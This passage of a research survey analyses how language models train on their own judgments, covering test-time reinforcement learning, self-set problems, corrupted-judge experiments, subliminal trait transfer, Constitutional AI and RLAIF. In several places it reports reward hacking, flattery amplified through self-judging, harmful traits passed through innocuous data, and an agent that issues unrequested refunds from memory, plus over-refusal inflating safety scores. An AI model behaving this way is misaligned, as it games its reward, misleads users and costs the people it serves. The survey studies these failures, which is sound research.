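| Slow teacher | 94.0 | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Both | 92.3 | 81.6 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| Answer key | 87.2 | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher prevented collapse on every dataset tested. Rephrasing prevented it on MATH but not on DAPO. This is understandable, because a model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to the rephrased one and still gets the reward. With a slow teacher, a new universal answer gets no reward until the teacher gives it too, which takes many steps. The same failure could still occur on a much longer run.

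Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their method sometimes does better than training with the answer key, as on GSM8K, the easiest of the four tests. But the base model scores 27.8 percent there and 72.4 percent on harder problems, so it clearly has trouble with the form of its answers. On the other three tests, training with the answer key does much better, especially on AIME. The method also relies on an outside model four times as large, Qwen3-32B, for the rephrasing.

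Their results conflict with those of Shafayat and colleagues on whether the labelling model should change. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, accuracy in this setting fell from 94.0 to 88.4 percent on GSM8K and from 54.4 to 51.7 percent on AMC. A teacher that changes slowly may therefore be better than one that is frozen or one that changes quickly, at least on these datasets.

Later methods produce the labels differently. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting discards all information about the minority answers, one of which may be correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The paper concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers.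 *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to check solutions, so that a verified minority answer can be chosen over a more common wrong one.

### Models that set their own problems

All these methods still need people to supply questions. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by turning one base model into two, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger trains first while the Solver stays fixed, earning reward for problems on which the Solver's answers disagree with one another. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of those problems, with its own majority answers as labels. *R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 6.49 points across mathematics tests after three rounds.

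VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the accuracy of the labels fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third, measured against a strong model such as GPT-4. This is hard to avoid because the Challenger looks for problems that divide the Solver's votes, and divided votes are the least reliable. If the Solver gives the right answer 55 percent of the time and one wrong answer otherwise, a majority of three votes is right 57 percent of the time, and a majority of 65 votes about 79 percent. If the Solver is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the wrong label more likely. The lead researcher told VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for the approach.

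*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies the loop by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and training the Solver only on problems of medium difficulty, some of them written by people. This keeps the problems closer to human ones, but a vote among the Solver's answers still can't determine the right answer to a problem that the Solver misunderstands.

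In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves programming puzzles, and the labels come from running the code in Python rather than from the model. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input is [3, 1, 3]. The solver may have to predict the output, [1, 3], or find an input that gives [1, 3], in which case [3, 1] is also correct. Or it may see several inputs and outputs with a short description and have to write the program, which is then tested on examples the solver has not seen.

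The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise one minus the success rate. For example, the reward is 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts. Like R-Zero's Challenger, the proposer is therefore trained to propose problems near the limit of what the solver can do, but here the answers to hard puzzles are as reliable as the answers to easy ones. The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

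| Qwen2.5 Coder model | Code, before | Code, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| 7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| 14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The mathematics gains are striking because the models practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues stress that larger models gained more. However, the 14-billion-parameter model started below the 7-billion one in mathematics, and their final scores differ by only four points. The larger model's lower starting score suggests that the starting scores understate what the base models could do.

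They also report that the 7B Coder model's overall average, 50.4, beat that of every comparable model trained on human-written problems. The best of those scored 48.6 and had started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model. Absolute Zero's reported gains from that same starting point give an average of about 46.8. So training on self-made puzzles worked nearly as well as training on tens of thousands of human-written problems, but not clearly better.

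Because Python does the checking, this is training on a verifiable reward and not self-enhancement in the strict sense. Relying on Python also narrows the range of tasks, since the method accepts only programs that run without errors and return the same output when run twice. Python checks only the final result. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way, occasionally wrote disturbing chains of thought, which the reward did not penalize.

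## Tests with corrupted feedback, harder tasks and inherited traits

A self-rewarding run may fail because of its judge, which is the obvious explanation, or because of its starting model, prompts or training settings. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the last three fixed and changed only the accuracy of the labels. This is the most direct test of whether a loop needs informative comparisons.

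### Reversing the judge's labels

They measured the judge's accuracy on the model's own current answers and called it self-reward fidelity. If $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for an answer and $o(x,y)$ the oracle's, both between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big].$$

With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of answers on which the model and the oracle agree.

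The main experiment applied the procedure of Yuan and colleagues to questions from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The model wrote five answers to each question and marked each one safe or unsafe. GPT-5 served as the oracle, and quality was the share of answers it labelled safe. Llama-3.1-8B started with a quality of 89.9 percent and a fidelity of 84.8 percent. Three ordinary rounds raised quality to 92.2 percent and fidelity to 91.1 percent.

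The researchers then repeated the run, but in the first round they reversed, with probability $\epsilon$, each label that matched the oracle's. This lowers the fidelity of the labels to $84.8 \times (1-\epsilon)$ percent, or 72.1 percent when $\epsilon = 0.15$. From the second round on, they reversed no labels and continued each run in two ways, with new answers judged either by the latest model, as usual, or by a frozen copy of the original model. The changes below are in percentage points of quality. Those for round 1 are the reported three-round totals minus the reported changes in the last two rounds.

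| Fidelity of first-round labels (%) | Change in round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3, updated judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge | Final quality, updated judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6 | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 | 90.2 |
| 76.3 | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 | 83.8 |
| 72.1 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 | 76.6 |
| 17.0 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 | 11.6 |

In the first two rows, quality rose in the round that used corrupted labels, so a developer who checked only then would have seen nothing wrong. The damage came later, when the model trained on its own labels.

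Both versions began the second round with the same model, so that damage came from the updated judge. It had gone through the corrupted training, and its new labels carried the damage forward. With the frozen judge, which had not gone through that training, quality stopped falling except at the lowest fidelity.

With no reversed labels, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5 percent with a frozen judge and 92.2 percent with an updated one, a difference of only 0.7 points. When 28 percent of the labels were reversed, updating the judge lowered the score by almost 13 points compared with freezing it.

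### Limits of the fidelity measure

A judge that marked every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9 percent at the start, higher than the real judge's 84.8 percent, but would have been useless for training. Fidelity equals quality plus the share of answers the judge rightly rejects, minus the share it wrongly rejects. It equals quality only when those two shares are the same, as they are for a judge that approves everything.

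Several failed runs ended close to that point. Llama-3.2-3B finished one with 45.4 percent quality and 44.4 percent fidelity. Zhu and colleagues saw the two figures converge in longer runs and concluded that the model could no longer tell good answers from bad. That may be right, but Qwen-2.5-7B finished a successful run with both figures at 90.1 percent. When a judge approves nearly everything, fidelity falls mostly because quality falls. The reversed labels are stronger evidence, because the researchers set the accuracy first and quality changed afterwards.

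This also helps explain why there is no general fidelity threshold. On the safety task, Llama-3.1-8B needed a fidelity above 80 percent to make clear gains. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen-3-4B improved from 32.2 to 34.6 percent with an initial fidelity of only 78.5 percent. Since about two-thirds of its answers were wrong at first, a judge that rejected every answer would have had a fidelity of 67.8 percent, and one that approved every answer 32.2 percent. A judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones could therefore not reach 78.5 percent on ARC, but it could reach 84.8 percent on the safety task.

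Some of the rise in the safety score from 89.9 to 92.2 percent may come from extra refusals. Under the judging instructions, an answer to a harmless question passes if it is ethical and contains nothing dangerous, so a model that refused every request would score close to 100 percent. The choice of oracle seems to matter less, since replacing GPT-5 as evaluator with a small safety classifier changed the final quality by at most one point in one stress test.

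### Disturbed prompts and a partial remedy

Zhu and colleagues also tested changes to the training prompts alone, leaving the labels as they were. One change concentrated training on questions where the model's verdicts were unreliable. The other added text that raised the model's scores without making its answers safer. The table shows quality on the safety task, in percent, after three rounds.

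| Model | Start | Undisturbed | Unreliable questions | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 32.1 |

Llama-3.2-3B lost 43 points without any interference. Its initial fidelity was 71.8 percent, and the quality of its judgments seems to have been the problem. When the researchers corrected about 30 percent or more of its wrong labels, raising fidelity to at least 80 percent, the model improved for one or two rounds and then levelled off. CREAM, which weakens training when successive models disagree, reduced the decline without interference, but the model still ended at 56.4 percent.

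Freezing the judge also prevented the later losses for Llama-3.1-8B. With unreliable questions, quality fell by 2.5 points in the first round with either judge. Over the next two rounds, it fell by another 12.9 points with the updated judge but rose by 0.3 points with the frozen one.

One set of parameters does both the answering and the judging, so an update meant for one job also affects the other. Let $L_J$ be a loss that is low when the model's verdicts match the oracle's, and let $g$ be the gradient used to train the answers. After a small step of size $\eta$,

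$$L_J(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_J(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla L_J, g\rangle.$$

Training the answers also improves the judge if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but makes it worse if wrong labels turn $g$ against $\nabla L_J$. This argument covers a single step. Proving that a loop must collapse would also require showing how a worse judge corrupts the next gradient, which Zhu and colleagues leave for future work.

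Their remedy weakens the parts of each update that would change the model's verdicts. At the start of every round, they take 16 fixed question-answer pairs and calculate how the log-odds of the verdict "safe" respond to each parameter. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for those 16 gradients, an update $\Delta$ becomes

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the predicted effect on the 16 verdicts and leaves changes in all other directions untouched. This raised the final quality of Llama-3.2-3B in the undisturbed run from 45.4 to 84.4 percent, still below its starting point. The other three models ended 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than without the remedy, and training Llama-3.1-8B took 2.4 percent longer.

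The method limits all changes in judgment, including good ones. In undisturbed training of Llama-3.1-8B, 45 percent of the change it removed (measured by squared size) would have improved the judge and 40 percent would have harmed it. With unreliable questions, 76 percent would have harmed it. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered quality in undisturbed training by 1.4 points, because the judge could learn less.

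Freezing the judge completely is simpler than the projection and worked about as well. With unreliable questions, Llama-3.1-8B finished at 87.7 percent with a frozen judge and 85.2 percent with the projection, while Qwen-2.5-7B finished at 79.4 and 81.7 percent, respectively. The projection depends on suitable examples. Pairs from the safety task improved Llama-3.1-8B by only about three points on disturbed runs with knowledge and science questions, compared with almost eleven on the safety task.

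### Small puzzles and larger ones

Logic puzzles have exact solutions, so researchers can compare a model's judgments with those of a perfect judge and control how hard the problems are. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann might say that Bob is a knave, while Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each additional person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 8 for three people to 256 for eight.

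The model trained on puzzles with two or three people and was tested on puzzles with two to eight. It wrote eight answers to each training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer was labelled correct if at least 60 percent of the judgments were positive and wrong if at least 60 percent were negative. The procedure discarded the rest and used the labelled answers for DPO. In the oracle version, the labels came from the answer key. The two-stage runs added a second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people. The table gives percent accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

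| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round, own judgments | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| One round, oracle | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Three rounds, own judgments | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Two stages, own judgments | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Two stages, oracle | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues emphasise that self-judged training leaves a persistent gap, but both the single round and the two-stage run achieved 62 percent of the improvement that training with the oracle produced. For a single round, the share was 54 percent on puzzles with two or three people and 65 percent on harder puzzles with six to eight. The oracle-trained model also struggled with large puzzles, so self-judging is not the main reason for the low scores there. However, the model judged only small puzzles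 in the single-round run, so the result shows that skills learned from small puzzles transfer to large ones, but not that the model can judge large ones.

In this setting, the model's own judgments could replace the answer key in the first stage of training, but they added little in the second stage if the first had used the answer key. When the model trained on its own judgments first and the answer key second, it reached 53.3 percent, the same as with the answer key in both stages. In the reverse order it reached at most 48.0 percent, compared with 46.6 percent after the first stage alone.

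A small check of the judge shows that even a weak signal can help. The untrained 4B model approved 52 percent of 50 correct answers and 42 percent of 50 incorrect ones. Given one answer of each kind, it labels both correctly with probability $0.52 \times 0.58 = 0.30$ and reverses both with probability $0.42 \times 0.48 = 0.20$. Otherwise it gives both the same label and no pair results. About 60 percent of the pairs it forms from such mixed answers are therefore labeled correctly. The same calculation gives 52 percent for the 1B model, which gained almost nothing from its own judgments. Its score rose from 7.8 to 8.4 percent at best and fell at other thresholds.

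After one round, the 4B model approved 62 percent of correct answers and only 18 percent of incorrect ones, so about 88 percent of its mixed pairs would have the right label. Training on answers improved the judge here, whereas it made Llama-3.2-3B a worse judge on the safety task. Yet a second round with these apparently better labels added only 2.6 points, while a second round with the answer key added 12.5. Labels that were 88 percent accurate should have produced a larger gain. The accuracy estimate may be too high, because it comes from only 100 answers, all to training puzzles. The remaining errors may also fall on the puzzles from which the model had most to learn.

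The largest model trained, Gemma 3 12B, came closest to the results of training with an oracle, which labels answers using the answer key. Its accuracy rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent when it revised answers after its own criticism and trained on the pairs in which a rejected answer became an accepted one. Training with the oracle gave 53.6 percent. The comparison is inexact because the oracle labelled only single attempts, not revisions. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse, improving from 17.3 to 19.4 percent with its own judgments and to 30.6 percent with the oracle.

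All the self-judged gains look like sharpening, which means the model becomes more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78 percent. Qi and colleagues conclude that sharpening is the loop's main effect. They do not report the 32-attempt measure for the oracle-trained models, so it is unclear whether correct labels would have helped the model solve puzzles it previously could not.

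Training on more varied problems from OpenThoughts3, a public reasoning dataset, brought smaller gains. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 percent on MATH-500 and did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot reliably judge open-ended solutions, though in their own check its verdicts on MATH problems were right 81 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 53 to 60 percent on the puzzles. The model's high starting accuracy may limit the gains as much, because it leaves fewer pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

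### Model size and unreliable labels

These puzzle results suggest that larger models benefit more from their own judgments, as Liang and colleagues also found for models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues report the opposite. In their experiments, continual training on self-generated data progressively degraded performance as model size increased. Because their largest model had only 7 billion parameters, this finding does not outweigh results from much larger models, but it is a reason not to assume that size always helps.

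Another of their experiments suggests why greater ability could sometimes do harm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice reading questions with different shares of the labels reversed. The model tended to fit the wrong labels, except when 40 to 60 percent of the labels were wrong, because such labels follow almost no rule. Smaller models had more trouble fitting wrong labels. With every label reversed, the larger model reached 100 percent accuracy on the training labels and did poorly on the test.

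In the safety experiment, the researchers chose at random which correct verdicts to reverse. A judge's own mistakes usually have a pattern, such as approving long answers. Training can partly average out random errors, but it learns a pattern, and labels that are always wrong are as easy to learn as labels that are always right. A biased judge's errors may therefore do more damage than the same number of random reversals.

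Unreliable labels can also be used for something less risky than DPO. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small models and people working under time limits to simulate error-prone supervisors. Supervised fine-tuning on these supervisors' flawed demonstrations still helped somewhat, but DPO on their flawed comparisons brought no further improvement.

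Iterative label refinement uses the same comparisons to repair the demonstrations. A model trained on the demonstrations writes alternative answers, and when the supervisor prefers an alternative to the existing answer, the alternative replaces it in the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised dataset produces the next model, and the process repeats. This worked better than DPO on mathematics, programming and safe instruction-following.

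A likely reason is that a wrong comparison does limited damage, since it replaces one answer with a worse one and leaves the rest of the dataset unchanged. In DPO, a wrong comparison also lowers the probability of the better answer. The supervisors in these experiments were weaker than the model they trained, so this is not strictly self-enhancement. But the method only needs comparisons that are right more often than not, which is also all that can be expected from a model that judges its own answers.

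### Traits that pass to the next model

The errors discussed so far could be found by reading the answers and checking the labels. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the format, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers, and traits passed through code and written reasoning too.

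The effect depended on a shared starting point. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the mathematical argument shows why. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let the teacher differ from them by a small change $d$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, under a squared loss, changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top} J d$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

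$$d^{\top}\big(\eta\, J^{\top} J d\big) = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different parameters, their derivatives would not match and the overlap might not be positive.

Self-enhancement usually meets this condition, because each model learns from answers written by a model with the same base. If training continues from the latest model, the next model has the trait anyway. The finding matters more for loops that restart from the base model in every round, as ReST-EM and I-SHEEP do, because the new model may pick up from the data some of the side effects that restarting would otherwise remove. A judge that removes every visibly bad answer would not prevent this, since the numbers in the experiment contained nothing visibly wrong.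 Training on answers from a different model family would probably weaken the effect, but those answers would lack whatever makes a model's own answers easy for it to learn from.

Some agents, which are models that act through tools, improve by keeping a record of past tasks or by writing tools for later use, and this gives them more ways to carry traits forward. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They examined changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, and found problems in all four, including in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

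Memory is the clearest example. A customer-service agent may find in its records that refunds led to high ratings, and then start giving refunds to customers who never asked for them. This can happen without any change to the agent's parameters, and even if each rating accurately reflects how a customer felt, because the ratings measure satisfaction but not the cost to the business. Agents that reuse tools have a similar problem, because a security flaw in one tool affects every later task that uses it. A frozen judge would not help in either case, since the trait is in the memory or the tool.

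### The amplification argument

One argument holds that AI feedback amplifies alignment failures as well as passing them on. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to flatter users. As a judge, it may also prefer flattering answers. Training on its verdicts then strengthens the tendency, so the next model writes more flattering answers and prefers them more strongly. This is one form of the objection by Kim and colleagues that a feedback loop can end up rewarding the judge's preferences instead of real quality.

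Their debate experiments also provide some evidence that a model's verdicts can depend on which model is arguing. In each debate, one model defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and a judge model chose between them. With GPT-4o as the judge, the choice was right 74.4 percent of the time when GPT-4o defended the right answer against GPT-4-Turbo, and 57.4 percent when the debaters swapped sides. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 67.5 and 60.3 percent. GPT-4o was probably the more persuasive debater, since both judges did better when it defended the right answer. But the swap changed accuracy by 17 points with GPT-4o as the judge and only 7 with GPT-4-Turbo, which is what self-preference would produce.

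Whether a flaw grows depends on what the judge makes of it. The earlier formula for the share of correct answers applies to flaws too, under the same assumptions. If $m$ is the share of answers with the flaw, and $s$ is the probability that the judge prefers the flawed answer when only one of two has it, the share after one round is

$$m' = m + m(1-m)(2s-1).$$

The flaw therefore grows only if $s$ is above one half. Suppose the judge favors the flaw more as it becomes more common in the model's answers, with $s = 0.4 + m$. A model that starts with the flaw in 5 percent of its answers has it in less than 2 percent after eight rounds, while one that starts at 15 percent reaches 68 percent. The rule is invented, but it shows how a loop can correct a rare flaw and amplify a slightly more common one. The safety experiment similarly turned from improvement to decline over a narrow range of fidelity.

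One reply to the argument is that shared parameters also spread improvements. In the undisturbed safety run, Llama-3.1-8B's share of unsafe answers fell from 10.1 to 7.8 percent without outside labels. Gemma 3 4B became a better judge of puzzles by learning to solve them. A model often recognises the kind of bad answer it sometimes writes, and its feedback then works against the flaw. This is a good argument against the claim that amplification is inevitable, but it does not apply to models such as Llama-3.2-3B, whose judgment was too poor from the start.

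Developers can also break the feedback between habit and taste by freezing the judge. The results with reversed labels strongly support this, but it works less well if the original judge already favours the flaw. In the example that starts at 15 percent, a frozen judge keeps $s$ at 0.55, and the flaw still spreads to 28 percent of answers in eight rounds, rather than 68 percent. Because the flaw spreads much more slowly, developers have more time to notice it.

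Detecting a damaged run takes relatively few outside labels. Zhu and colleagues estimated fidelity from small samples of oracle-labelled answers. With 32 labels, repeated estimates had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points, small enough to distinguish a healthy run at 91.1 percent from a damaged one at 74.4. With 256 labels, the standard deviation was between 1 and 2 points, which would probably also reveal a drop from 84.8 to 80.6. The puzzle experiments suggest that a final stage of training on correct labels can then make up for poor labels earlier.

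Both measures require an oracle that can recognise the flaw. GPT-5 can identify most unsafe answers, and a puzzle has an answer key. But Kim and colleagues are concerned with tasks that people cannot check, where the only judges may be models that miss the same flaws. If the judge and the oracle both approve a flawed answer, fidelity counts it as agreement.

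## How AI developers use AI feedback in practice

In most of the experiments above, the model's own judgments were the main feedback for several rounds. Developers report using AI judgments more cautiously, mainly where no program or answer key can check the output, and relying on human labels or outside checks for much of the rest.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful, even with harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles for it to apply. Steps 1 to 3 make up the first stage of the procedure, and steps 4 to 6 make up the second.

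1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The same model criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, reads both along with a principle and gives a probability that each is the less harmful.
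5. A preference model (another name for a reward model) learns from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to score highly with the preference model.

People still supplied all the helpfulness labels, while AI supplied all the harmlessness labels. The procedure ran once, and the feedback model did not change while the assistant was being trained.

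Critiques made little difference for large models, which revised almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision. This is probably because the request to remove harmful content already specifies what kind of fault to look for. Many of the critiques were also inaccurate or overstated. The researchers judged that the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness scores, but the helpfulness scores fell.

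When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between two answers, the probabilities it assigned to them were close to 0 or 100 percent, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Training on labels closer to 50 percent produces a smaller score difference between the two answers, and CREAM later used this effect to limit the damage from doubtful labels.

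In 2022, crowdworkers who chatted with the models rated the largest one trained with AI feedback, which had 52 billion parameters, as less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels and similarly helpful. Some of this advantage may come from a change in how crowdworkers judged answers. The human labels dated from a period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question. The models trained on human labels were therefore tested against a different standard from the one they had learned.

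Training for too long also produced reward hacking. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. This is a practical advantage of the method, because changing a written principle is much quicker than collecting thousands of new human labels.

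Anthropic has continued to use forms of AI feedback to train Claude. In a 2024 post about Claude's character, the company described how Claude wrote messages relevant to a desired trait, answered each in several ways and ranked its own answers. The company then trained a preference model on the rankings. Claude generated all the data, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed its behaviour. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Neither account compares the resulting model with one trained without such rankings.

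### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a more even comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with reward models that had learned from either human or AI labels. The largest PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels, judging each pair of answers in both orders. People then ranked the trained models' answers without ties. The table shows how often, in percent, they preferred the first model named to the second.

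| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over fine-tuned baseline | 71 | 63 |
| Human feedback over fine-tuned baseline | 73 | 64 |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50 | 52 |
| AI feedback from a judge of equal size, over baseline | 68 | not tested |
| Direct scores from a judge of equal size, over baseline | 74 | 66 |

AI feedback did about as well as human feedback, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on either kind of feedback made answers longer, but the trained models still beat the baseline after the researchers corrected for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the same correction. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

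In a separate test of harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 percent of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76 percent after human feedback and 64 percent for the baseline. These results are harder to interpret because the evaluators rated each answer on its own as harmless or harmful, so an evasive answer could do as well as one that engaged with the question.

The fourth row is more relevant to self-enhancement, because the judge there was no larger than the model in training. It agreed with human preferences on only 62.7 percent of summary pairs, compared with 78.0 percent for the largest judge. Yet the model trained with its feedback beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the model trained with the largest judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. A reward model trained on thousands of noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels,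 provided the errors have no consistent pattern.

Both agreement figures would probably be lower on the pairs a training loop produces. For summaries, Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the human raters were confident of their choice, which excludes most close pairs. They also note that human raters agreed with one another on 73 to 77 percent of pairs, but that estimate covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't show that the largest judge matched a person.

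In the last row there is no separate reward model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the judge gives an answer a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of an 8, the answer scores 7.4, so two answers can get different scores even if 7 is the most likely rating for both. On summaries, evaluators preferred the model trained directly on these scores in 60 percent of comparisons with a model trained using the same small judge and a reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as the answers change.

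For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, so the setup included no stronger teacher, and people evaluated the results. This makes the 66 percent win rate some of the best evidence that a model can improve from its own judgments. However, Lee and colleagues used a frozen judge for a single phase of training and did not test what would happen if the improved model became the next judge.

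### Judges anchored to known answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, uses different feedback for different types of task. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses rules to check the final answers to mathematics problems that have a definite result, and test cases to check programs. It uses such rules wherever it can because a model cannot easily manipulate them. For questions with a free-form reference answer, a reward model judges whether the response matches it. For creative writing and other tasks with no definite answer, the reward model judges the response using only the question and the response itself. DeepSeek trained the reward model from a DeepSeek-V3 checkpoint on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, which was meant to reduce reward hacking.

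DeepSeek-V3 also evaluates its own answers to open-ended questions several times, and a vote over the evaluations serves as the training signal. The developers present this as a form of Constitutional AI and credit it with better results in subjective evaluations. Human annotators still checked the supervised fine-tuning data that an earlier DeepSeek model had produced for writing, role-play and simple questions.

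Voting over verdicts does not always help. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement in accuracy by averaging five reasoned judgments, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging made their judge agree less with people. DeepSeek then trained a judge so that combining its repeated judgments would improve the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method, self-principled critique tuning, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. For every prompt and set of answers, the judge writes its own principles, then a critique based on them, and then a score for each answer.

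A preliminary test showed why the judge needed training. The table gives percent accuracy on two sets of comparisons, one with difficult chat answers and one with instructions that a program can check.

| Judge and principles | Difficult chat | Checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
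| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help, although Gemma gained almost five points on the chat comparisons. The filtered set contained only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. If the researchers filtered them on the test comparisons, as their description suggests, the extra gain partly reflects knowledge of the right answers.

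Training the judge then takes two stages. In the first, a model writes principles, critiques and scores for answers whose ranking is already known. The researchers discard its wrong judgments, along with comparisons it always gets right, and fine-tune on the rest. For comparisons the model can't judge correctly, the researchers tell it which answer is best and have it write a critique to match. These critiques sometimes skip the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the known best answer gets the highest score and −1 if it does not.

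In use, the judge scores the answers several times in shuffled order and adds up the scores. Eight rounds on a scale from 1 to 10 give totals between 8 and 80, so answers that tie in one round can get different totals over eight. A second reward model, trained to recognise faulty judgments, guides the vote. The judge writes its own criteria but trains on preference labels from outside, so it learns to reproduce those labels, including any mistakes in them.

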